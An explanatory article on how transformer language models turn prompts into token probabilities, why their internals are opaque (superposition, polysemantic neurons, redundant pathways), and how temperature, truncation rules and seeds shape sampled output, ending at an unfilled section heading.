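# Why large language models are opaque and hard to predict, and what sampling temperature does to their outputs

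## How a language model turns a prompt into text

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces comes next. The chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To write a reply, the software around the model picks one entry, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it picks a special marker that means "stop".

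Nearly all of these models share a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with other numbers that represent the text. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights. Pietsch (2026) points out in *Words as Difference Makers* that the recipe is surprisingly simple. It is a series of vector and matrix operations, which consist largely of multiplying and adding. The resulting behaviour is still hard to explain and often hard to predict. The short prompt "The capital of France is" can illustrate most of how the model works.

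### From words to lists of numbers

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or sometimes a punctuation mark. This prompt becomes five tokens, one for each word. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose design is fully public, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some recent models have more than 200,000.

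Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Typically the model then adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence, since word order would otherwise be lost. The sum is the starting value of a list of numbers kept for that token position, which every layer of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It is 12,288 numbers long in the largest version of GPT-3. These numbers are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text, whereas the weights stay the same.

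The stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. Layers only add to it, so the final vector at any position equals the starting vector plus everything the layers contributed. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

At first, the stream at the position of "is" holds information only about the word "is". A model that predicted the next token from that alone could at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues analyze this case, a transformer with no layers. Given "is", its predictions would be the same whether the sentence was about France or football.

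Attention heads supply what is missing by moving information from one position to another. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 of these small units in every layer. For each position, a head multiplies the stream by three tables of weights to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including "is" by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The sum is that position's score, and a close match gives a high one. The head converts the scores into shares that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors. It then multiplies this average by another table of weights and adds the result to the stream at "is".

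*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, works through the arithmetic for the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". Scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 become, after a scaling step, shares of about 31, 44 and 25 per cent. In the France prompt, a head that gives "France" a large share will carry information about France to the last position. Information can only travel from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. The model makes its prediction from that position.

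A feed-forward layer follows attention and handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function (in the original transformer, one that replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second table and adds the result back to the stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a rough division of labour in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts. For this prompt, attention could plausibly bring "capital" and "France" together at the position of "is", and feed-forward layers could then add something that points towards "Paris". But finding out what a given model does takes experiments on its internals, and Barez and colleagues warn that a pathway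 researchers identify this way may be one of several that produce the same answer.

One attention layer and one feed-forward layer make a block. The largest GPT-3 has 96 blocks in a row.

### Scores, probabilities and the draw

After the last block, the model compares the final vector at "is" with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. It again multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and some models then add a constant for each token. The result is a raw score for each token, called a logit, so GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, produces that many logits.

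Logits can be negative and don't add up to a fixed total. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. A setting called temperature divides the logits before this step, but it is 1 in what follows, so it has no effect. Hydari and Iqbal apply softmax to four invented logits. The table pairs their numbers with four possible continuations of the France prompt, purely for illustration.

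| Next token | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Slice of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| a | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| located | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| Lyon | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

A well-trained model would presumably give Paris a higher probability than this. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the expected order for the similar prompt "The capital of Germany is", with Berlin most likely, Bonn much less likely, and Paris even less likely.

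Engineers call the computation that turns text into probabilities the forward pass. In a standard model it involves no chance, so the same tokens and the same weights, under the same numerical conditions, give the same probabilities. The network applies the same layers in the same order every time. Hydari and Iqbal stress this lack of randomness because people often imagine the network following random paths of reasoning.

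Any randomness enters afterwards, when a separate piece of code called the decoder chooses a token. Greedy decoding uses no randomness and always takes the token with the highest score, here "Paris". In sampling, the decoder generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose slice of that range contains it, so 0.40 yields "Paris" and 0.71 yields "a". The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure that starts from a value called the seed and produces the same series of numbers whenever the seed is the same.

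The system then adds the chosen token to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. If the token was "a", the text is now "The capital of France is a", and the next set of probabilities covers words that might follow that, such as "city". This is normal, and every later choice starts from the altered text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are up to 50,000^20, or roughly 9.5 × 10^93, possible continuations twenty tokens long. Most of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but the rest are still too many to list.

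The output can have more serious consequences when software turns it into an action. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, the model in a customer-support system may write a command to look up an order or a command to escalate the case, and a difference of a few tokens determines which happens.

### Where the rules come from

People write the tokenizer, design the layers and choose the training procedure, but a training program finds the weights by optimisation. It takes a passage from a huge collection of text, hides a token, and checks how much probability the model gave to that token. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Using the numbers in the table, the loss is about 0.45 if the passage continues with "Paris" and about 3.96 if it continues with "Lyon". The program then works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and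 changes all the weights slightly in those directions. Training repeats this step, called gradient descent, across billions of words.

No one programs a language model with the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or with a rule that a noun may follow "a". Pietsch observes that the architecture has no built-in assumptions about the syntax or semantics of language, and that both end up entirely in the weights. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can look for the line of code responsible, but a language model's code runs the same multiplications and additions whether the answer is right or wrong. Elhage and colleagues note that the makers and users of a large model routinely discover things it can do, some of them harmful, years after its training has ended.

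A model at this stage continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant or a reasoner by changing its weights, but does not change the generation loop. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers compared a model before and after post-training. They found that post-training made an assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appear in the activations while the model was still processing the user's message.

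Many current models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the answer. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this text is a token sequence like any other, so with sampling, two runs can diverge at any of its tokens. The text is also not a dependable record of the computation. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that such explanations can systematically misrepresent what drove the answer.

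### Opacity, determinism, reproducibility and predictability

Complaints that a model is "random" or "a black box" tend to conflate four different properties, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A model is opaque when we have no usable explanation of why it produced an output, even with full access to its weights. Anyone can download GPT-2, feed it the France prompt and print every number it computes to produce the next token, but the printout would not explain why the model chose that token.

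A system is deterministic if the same complete input always gives the same output. For a model that samples, the complete input includes the seed. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2 on an ordinary processor, gives both the same seed and has each sample 40 tokens. In the set-up they specify, the two texts should match token for token. As long as the texts so far are the same, both copies compute the same probabilities. The shared seed gives them the same random draw, so they choose the same next token and the texts remain the same.

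Setting the temperature to 0 turns off sampling but does not guarantee reproducible output. Someone who sends the same long question to a commercial service twice may well get two different replies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites several studies that found such variation, both in wording and in how often the answers were correct. Hydari and Iqbal trace much of it to servers processing many customers' requests together, which can shift the logits very slightly. Developers can truthfully say that each step of the computation is deterministic even though users see the answers change. As *Stochastic CHAOS* explains, developers count all the requests processed together as the input, while users count only their own and cannot control what other customers send.

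Predictability is the ability to say what the output will be, or how likely it is, without running the model on that input. It depends on what the person making the prediction knows. Most people could predict that a good chatbot will name Paris when asked for the capital of France, even if they don't know how the model works and the wording varies between runs. A system's answer can therefore be easy to predict even though the system is opaque and its exact wording may not be reproducible.

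A process can also be transparent and repeatable but still hard to predict. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Number Generation* (2015), from the US standards institute, specifies deterministic methods for producing random-looking bits with standard cryptographic tools. The methods are public, and the same seed gives the same bits on any machine that implements the standard correctly. Yet the generators are designed so that someone without the seed can't guess the next bit better than by tossing a coin. Even someone with the seed is expected to have no shortcut, and must run the procedure to learn the millionth bit.

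Researchers disagree about why language models are unpredictable and how much of the unpredictability can be removed. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, and engineers may be able to remove the variation that remains on commercial servers. But even a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt can do something unexpected on a prompt that nobody has tried. To the extent that this is the main difficulty, it comes from what training put into the weights, and researchers must either learn to interpret the weights or measure the model's behaviour from outside well enough to forecast it.

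## How temperature changes the odds of each token

In the France example the temperature was 1, so dividing the logits by it changed nothing. For any positive temperature T, a token i with logit z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where exp(x) is e raised to the power x and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The division comes after the forward pass, so it affects neither the weights nor the logits at that step. Developers typically use this parameter when a model generates text and not while they train it, as Pietsch notes.

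Every token's probability has the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. The odds of token i against token j are exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so at a given temperature they depend only on the gap between the two logits. With a gap of 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1. Halving T doubles the exponent, which squares the odds to about 7.4 to 1. Raising T from 1 to 2 instead takes the square root of the original odds, giving about 1.6 to 1.

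The table applies the formula to a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 4 and 2. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely.

| Temperature | Logit 5 | Logit 4 | Logit 2 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | 0.001 |
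| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 3.5% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 1.37 |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 1.57 |

At T = 1 the formula is the ordinary softmax, which leaves the learned distribution unchanged. As T shrinks towards 0, the odds in favour of the top token grow without limit and sampling approaches greedy decoding. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software generally just takes the top token. As T grows, every z_i/T approaches 0 and the choice approaches a uniform draw. For GPT-2, each token's probability would approach 1 in 50,257, whatever the prompt.

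Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Raising it narrows the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" but can't make "Lyon" more likely. The same temperature can also affect models differently. If another model's logits were 10, 8 and 4, it would need T = 2 to produce the T = 1 row of the table, so a setting of 0.7 may give less varied output on one model than on another.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that we can get the same result without the logits by raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. This helps with commercial services that disclose only probabilities. Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, a paper presenting a tool for close reading of model outputs, examines one point in a reply from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most likely next token was "the", at 15.11 per cent, but the draw selected "concerning",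 at 11.76 per cent. The odds in favour of "the" were therefore about 1.3 to 1. If these are T = 1 values, the odds would be only 1.7 to 1 at T = 0.5, and even at T = 0.1 "concerning" would have about one chance in thirteen against "the".

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example at the other extreme, a prompt that describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1 the next token is "light" with a probability of 98.3 per cent and "sunlight" with a probability of 1.3 per cent. At T = 3 these probabilities are 34.4 and 8.1 per cent. The odds of "light" against "sunlight" fall from 76 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is the cube root, as the formula requires. The combined probability of the six most likely tokens falls from 99.9 per cent to about 54 per cent. The rest is spread across the many other tokens in the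 vocabulary, each of which is still very unlikely.

### Entropy at one step and over a whole text

Entropy rises down the table, and for fixed logits it never falls as T rises. This follows from the entropy formula H = ln Z − μ/T, where Z is the denominator of the softmax formula and μ is the average logit, weighted by each token's current probability. H is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

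*Jeva* (2026) sets out the derivatives. As T rises, the probability of token i changes at the rate p_i(μ − z_i)/T², so tokens with below-average logits gain and those with above-average logits lose. The average logit therefore falls, at the rate Var(z)/T², where Var(z) is the variance of the logits under the current probabilities. When we differentiate H, the terms in μ cancel and leave

dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

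This slope can't be negative because a variance can't be negative. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves the same formula and adds that entropy strictly rises unless all the logits are equal. Both papers derive the formula for the scores inside attention heads, but the same algebra applies to token logits because they go through the same softmax.

As the temperature rises, a single token's probability may still go up and then down. In the example, the probability of the token with logit 4 rises until T is about 4.3, where it reaches nearly 35 per cent and the average logit has dropped to 4. At higher temperatures, the token's probability falls back towards a third.

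This result applies to one draw from one set of logits and doesn't extend to whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro challenge the common claim that a higher temperature makes a language model's output more diverse. A small example shows how the claim can fail. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, that A leads to 1,024 equally likely continuations, and that B leads to only one. The entropy of the complete text is the entropy of the first choice plus the average entropy of what follows. At T = 1 that is 0.47 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.47 bits. At T = 2 the odds of A against B fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. The entropy of the first choice rises to 0.81 bits, but A, the source of nearly all the variety, now comes up only 75 per cent of the time, so the total falls to 8.31 bits. Whether real prompts behave this way has to be measured.

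### Small odds over a long text

A small chance of departing from the top token at each step adds up over a long reply. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 500 steps along the greedy path. The chance of taking it every time is 0.99^500, so the greedy text appears in about 0.7 per cent of runs. Half the runs will have departed from it by the 69th token, and the text that follows need not match the greedy version. Some departures only replace a word with a synonym, but others may change the answer.

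Temperature has a large effect here because it alters the odds at all 500 steps. In a simplified case, each step has only one rival token, with probability 0.01. At T = 0.5, the odds against the rival rise from 99:1 to 9,801:1, and the greedy text appears in about 95 per cent of runs. At T = 0.7, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a common setting for factual tasks, it appears in about 49 per cent. At T = 2, it appears in roughly 2 runs in 10^21.

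Real text is less regular than this. Many steps are nearly certain, but a single uncertain one can send most runs off the greedy path. At Berry's position in the Gemini reply, if we again treat the probabilities as T = 1 values, about 85 per cent of runs would leave that path there.

### The greedy text may not be the likeliest text

At temperature 0, each token is the most probable one given the tokens before it, but the resulting text isn't necessarily the most probable text as a whole.

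Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete text that begins with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, which gives that text a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A, the more likely first token, and so produces a text one-sixth as likely as the most likely one.

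Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At T = 0.5, the probability of A rises from 60 to 69 per cent. If B's other continuation is a single token with a probability of 10 per cent, the most likely text drops from 36 per cent of runs to about 30, and its share approaches zero as T approaches 0.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) compare low-temperature sampling with what they call the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to some power and then rescales once over all texts. They call it a common misconception that the two are the same. At T = 0.5, the decoder in effect squares the total probability of all texts that begin with A. The power distribution with exponent 2 squares the probability of each complete text first and then adds up the results. The ten texts that begin with A each have a small probability, so their squares add up to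 very little. The power distribution would therefore begin with A only about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for low-temperature sampling. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that temperature reweights next tokens without any information about the answers they lead to.

Adjusting the temperature adds almost no computation. Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require a sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program picks a random position in a draft, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and then accepts or rejects the new version, based largely on how probable the two texts are. They report results on mathematics, coding and science questions that nearly match, and sometimes beat, those of models trained further by reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). However,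 *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers fail to reproduce the power distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from the power distribution itself.

### Where the name comes from

The accept-or-reject procedure descends from a 1953 method by Metropolis and colleagues for simulating physical systems, and the word "temperature" comes from the same branch of physics. When a system is in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, the probability of finding it in a state with energy E follows the Boltzmann distribution. This probability is proportional to exp(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Replacing each energy with the negative of a logit gives the softmax formula with temperature. Likely tokens correspond to low-energy states, and raising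 the temperature shifts probability towards higher-energy states, which correspond to less likely tokens.

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, brought the idea into neural networks. The units in their network were either on or off, and the network's "energy" measured how badly a combination of on and off units violated a set of constraints. If units flip only when that lowers the energy, the network can get stuck in a state that no single flip improves, even though much better states exist, so they made the choice random. A unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is how much switching on would lower the energy and T is "a parameter that acts like temperature". Softmax at temperature T gives the same probability to the first of two options with logits ΔE and 0.

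Ackley and colleagues recommended starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it, by analogy with annealing, the slow cooling of a material. At first, small energy differences have little effect on the network, and it reaches a promising region of states. As the temperature falls, it settles into one of the better states there.

According to Mattei and Loureiro, Hinton and colleagues popularised combining temperature with softmax in 2015. An early use of it for generating text appeared the same year in Andrej Karpathy's blog post on recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. The statistician David Cox had applied the same rescaling in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were overconfident or underconfident.

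Unlike the Boltzmann machine, a text generator doesn't use the formula to find a low-energy state, and its temperature usually stays fixed throughout a reply. The decoder can compute the sum over one token's alternatives exactly, so it doesn't have to run until it reaches equilibrium.

### Cutting the list of candidates

Softmax gives every token some probability at any positive temperature, including tokens that make no sense in the context. Decoders therefore often remove unlikely tokens before sampling and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) credit the two best-known rules for removing tokens to Fan and colleagues (2018) and Holtzman and colleagues (2020).

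Fan's rule, top-k, keeps the k most likely tokens. Because k is fixed, a decoder with k = 50 keeps 49 alternatives to "light" in the rainbow sentence, even though hardly any make sense, and may discard good words at the start of a story. Holtzman's rule, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches p, so the list is short when one token dominates and long when many are plausible.

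Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* illustrates it with a fraction of 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.08 if the top token has a probability of 0.8, but 0.005 if it has a probability of only 0.05.

The order in which the decoder applies temperature and these rules can change which tokens it keeps. Take the three tokens with logits 5, 4 and 2, a min-p fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. If the decoder applies min-p first, it uses the probabilities at T = 1, where the third token has 3.5 per cent, below the cutoff of 7.1 per cent. The decoder removes that token, and temperature then gives the other two probabilities of 62 and 38 per cent. If the decoder applies temperature first, the third token has 12 per cent, above the new cutoff of 5.5 per cent, so it stays and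 is drawn about one time in eight. Top-p with p = 0.9 gives the same two outcomes, because the first two tokens hold over 96 per cent at T = 1 but just under 88 per cent at T = 2. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature doesn't change their ranking.

When temperature is applied before min-p, min-p keeps a token if its logit is within T × ln(1/m) of the highest logit, where m is the chosen fraction of the top token's probability. With m = 0.1, this margin doubles from 2.3 at T = 1 to 4.6 at T = 2.

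*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and Nguyen and colleagues both describe applying temperature before cutting unlikely tokens. With that order, in the rainbow example at T = 3, top-p discards only about a tenth of the probability and still allows "water" and "moisture", whereas min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9 per cent, and "sunlight", at 19.1. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the inventors of min-p applied temperature after the cut in their first study with human raters and before it in their second. (They also reanalysed the results and concluded that min-p did not beat the older methods in quality or diversity.) A description such as "temperature 2, min-p 0.1" is therefore incomplete unless it says which was applied first.

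Ding and colleagues argue that raising the temperature before a cut mixes two effects, since it evens out the odds among sensible candidates and also lets in nonsense. Their rule, min-k, sorts the logits and cuts at the steepest drop near the top of the list, with each drop measured as a share of the full range from highest to lowest. Temperature divides the drops and the range by the same number, so the shares don't change. The list of candidates is therefore identical at every temperature, and T affects only the choice among them. A developer could get much the same separation with top-p or min-p by cutting before applying temperature, but min-k works in either order.

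All these rules set the probability of a removed token to zero at that step. An output that needs such a token goes from rare to impossible, which matters when estimating how often a system does something unusual.

### What a seed fixes

The seed determines the random numbers that the decoder draws. It doesn't affect each token's slice of the line from 0 to 1, which depends on the logits, the temperature and any cut.

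The same seed can therefore give different texts at different temperatures, even for the same prompt. With the three tokens in their usual order and none removed, a draw of 0.8785 selects the first token at T = 0.5, the second at T = 1 and the third at T = 2. Changing the prompt also moves the slices, so runs with the same seed but different prompts share only the random numbers. The seed has no effect with greedy decoding.

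A seed makes sampling repeatable only if everything else stays the same, which the user of a commercial service can't ensure. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI lets users set a seed and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes in the service, but promises only "mostly consistent" results. A new software version can also alter the output despite a fixed seed. Even a tiny shift in the logits moves the boundaries between slices, and if a draw falls between the old boundary and the new one, the decoder picks a different token. (Similar shifts can change greedy output when the top two tokens are almost tied.)

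An answer can be unusual even when the seed is fixed. The seed selects one text from the distribution, which could be the answer the model gives nine times in ten or one it gives once in a thousand runs. We can't find out which by repeating the run with the same seed, because that only produces the same text again.

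## The case that models are opaque because of how they store what they learn

Temperature and the seed control how the decoder chooses among the model's probabilities, but they don't explain why the model gave "Paris" a high probability. That reason is hard to find. One explanation is that training makes models opaque by storing what they learn in a form people can't easily read.

### What is left when nothing is secret

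Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. The first is secrecy, when a company or state doesn't disclose how its system works. The second is lack of expertise, since most people can't read code. The third is a mismatch between how a learning algorithm reaches a result, by optimising over many variables at once, and the kind of reasoning people can follow as an explanation.

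Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy, and training or expert help makes up for the lack of expertise. Neither removes the mismatch, so a printout of everything GPT-2 computes doesn't explain its choice of token. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron.

Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, judged that as of early 2023 no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. Researchers had coarse tools that could test for a few specific kinds of information, such as how a model represents colours. Several other methods that had seemed to give insight turned out to be severely misleading. Bowman, who was at New York University and Anthropic, believed that the developers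 of these models broadly shared his view. Because the models have hundreds of billions of connections, he wrote, any precise explanation was "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand".

The first part of that judgement is now partly out of date. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to mid-2026, describe sparse autoencoders, which have extracted millions of separate features from large models, and circuit tracing, which follows such features to a predicted token. But they write that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time, and researchers still struggle to summarise the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Training one of the tracing tools on a model with 9 billion weights can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues consider the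 largest models out of reach. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds only partial explanations, and only for processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

Neurons are an obvious place to look for what a model has learned. In a feed-forward layer, they are the numbers output by the non-linear function in the middle, and the largest GPT-3 model has about 49,000 per layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins by saying that it would be convenient if each neuron matched one feature, meaning one property of the input that the model represents internally. In an ideal image classifier, for instance, one neuron would fire only for red and another only for left-facing curves. Researchers could then label the neurons one by one.

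According to Barez and colleagues, a neuron for "blue" would have to be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and artificially raising or lowering its activity would have to push the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons don't behave like this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the same neuron can react to cities, date formats, program code or proper names in different contexts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic ("having several meanings").

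A network can also represent one concept as a pattern over many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Hinton and colleagues discussed this idea, called distributed representation, in 1986.

Suppose a network represents two features with two units. Feature A sets both units to 0.707, while feature B sets the first to 0.707 and the second to −0.707. Each unit reacts to both features, so neither unit has a meaning of its own, but the network has lost no information. To read feature A, it can multiply both units' values by 0.707 and add the results, which gives 1 if only A is active and 0 if only B is.

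Anyone who knows the right directions can therefore read the features exactly, but finding those directions is hard. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream treats any one entry as special, so a feature may lie along any direction. There is therefore no reason to start the search with the individual entries. In GPT-3, a direction is a list of 12,288 numbers, and nothing in the model identifies which directions represent features.

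### Five features in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, language models store many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement in very small networks. One of their networks had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the features were rare enough, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

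Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The network stores a set of active features by adding their directions, which gives a single point in the plane. To read a feature, it multiplies each of the point's coordinates by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the results. If only one feature is active, at full strength, its reading is 1. Its two neighbours read 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and the other two read −0.81. A threshold then removes every reading of 0.31 or less. The table numbers the features in order around the pentagon.

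| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Features reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

When only feature 1 is active, the threshold removes both false readings. The network also correctly recovers two neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, each lowers the other's reading by 0.81, to 0.19, and the network detects neither. Feature 2 lies between them and gains 0.31 from each, so the network reports it as active when it isn't.

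A better threshold wouldn't fix this. Features 1 and 3 together at full strength produce the same two stored numbers as feature 2 alone at 62 per cent, so nobody could tell from those numbers which had happened.

The arrangement works well when features are sparse, meaning each is active on only a few inputs. Suppose each of the five features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. A network that stored two features cleanly and ignored the other three would make a mistake whenever an ignored feature was active, on about one input in 34. The pentagon fails mainly when two features that aren't neighbours are active together, on about one input in 2,000. Training reduces the average error, so it favours the pentagon.

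When features are active 90 per cent of the time, the result reverses and the clean network does better. It could treat the three missing features as always on, and would then get all five right on 73 per cent of inputs. The pentagon, with the same threshold, would do so on about 4 per cent.

Most properties of text are sparse in this sense. A football report seldom involves the refraction of light or Portuguese verbs. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, most possible collisions never happen, because the features involved are rarely active at the same time. A large model also has many more dimensions than a plane. Two random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.009, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. If a hundred such features were active at once, together they would disturb the reading of another by only about 0.09.

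Superposition would also explain why so many neurons have several meanings. If feature 1 of the pentagon points along the horizontal axis, the first of the two stored numbers is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Someone who recorded only that number would see it change with all five features.

*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. But next-token training only reduces prediction error, so a property that is important for safety but rarely appears in the training text would presumably be stored like any other rare feature.

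Overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. Suppose training has produced a connection in the next layer that reads feature 1 and raises the score of "Paris". The connection reads along the direction of feature 1, which features 2 and 5 partly share, so they also raise that score, by 31 per cent as much. A researcher studying the weights would find links from these two features to "Paris" that serve no purpose, with nothing to mark them as accidental. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such links as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a single output to explaining a model in general. On any one prompt, features 2 and 5 are probably inactive, in which case the accidental links have no effect. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding these links was their main reason for tracing single prompts.

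### Size, spare routes and context

Even if every neuron in a model had one meaning, the model would still be hard to explain because of its size. A decision tree, a set of nested if-then questions, is one of the most readable kinds of model, but nobody can understand a whole tree with a million branches. Reading GPT-3's 175 billion weights at one per second would take more than 5,500 years. The order of the weights doesn't help either, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the output the same. Ten neurons in a layer can therefore be arranged in about 3.6 million equivalent ways.

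Models also tend to have more than one way of producing the same answer. Researchers can test what a part does by switching it off and seeing what goes wrong, but if either of two parts is enough to produce "Paris", switching off one of them changes nothing, and a researcher could conclude that neither matters. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. They have also seen "self-repair", in which other components change their behaviour and take over the work of a part that the researchers had switched off. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's knowledge of that concept by editing a different place.

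A model can use different procedures for variants of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary, so it is risky to generalise from the prompts a researcher happened to study. Attention brings information from the whole text so far into each prediction, so what a part of the model does on one prompt may depend on words that another prompt lacks. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit that reproduces a behaviour on the test examples may leave out edge cases, redundant pathways and context-dependent variations.

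Explanations of much smaller networks have also needed repeated correction. Barez and colleagues recount the case of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that covers them. All three groups had complete access to the networks and were studying a task that, unlike writing a helpful reply, has a precise mathematical description.

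A network may also use concepts that don't correspond to any human category, as Barez and colleagues allow. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information. If such concepts exist, researchers could separate every feature perfectly and still be unable to label some of them. This is the hardest form of Burrell's mismatch, and researchers have done little work on it so far.

### How much of the case depends on superposition

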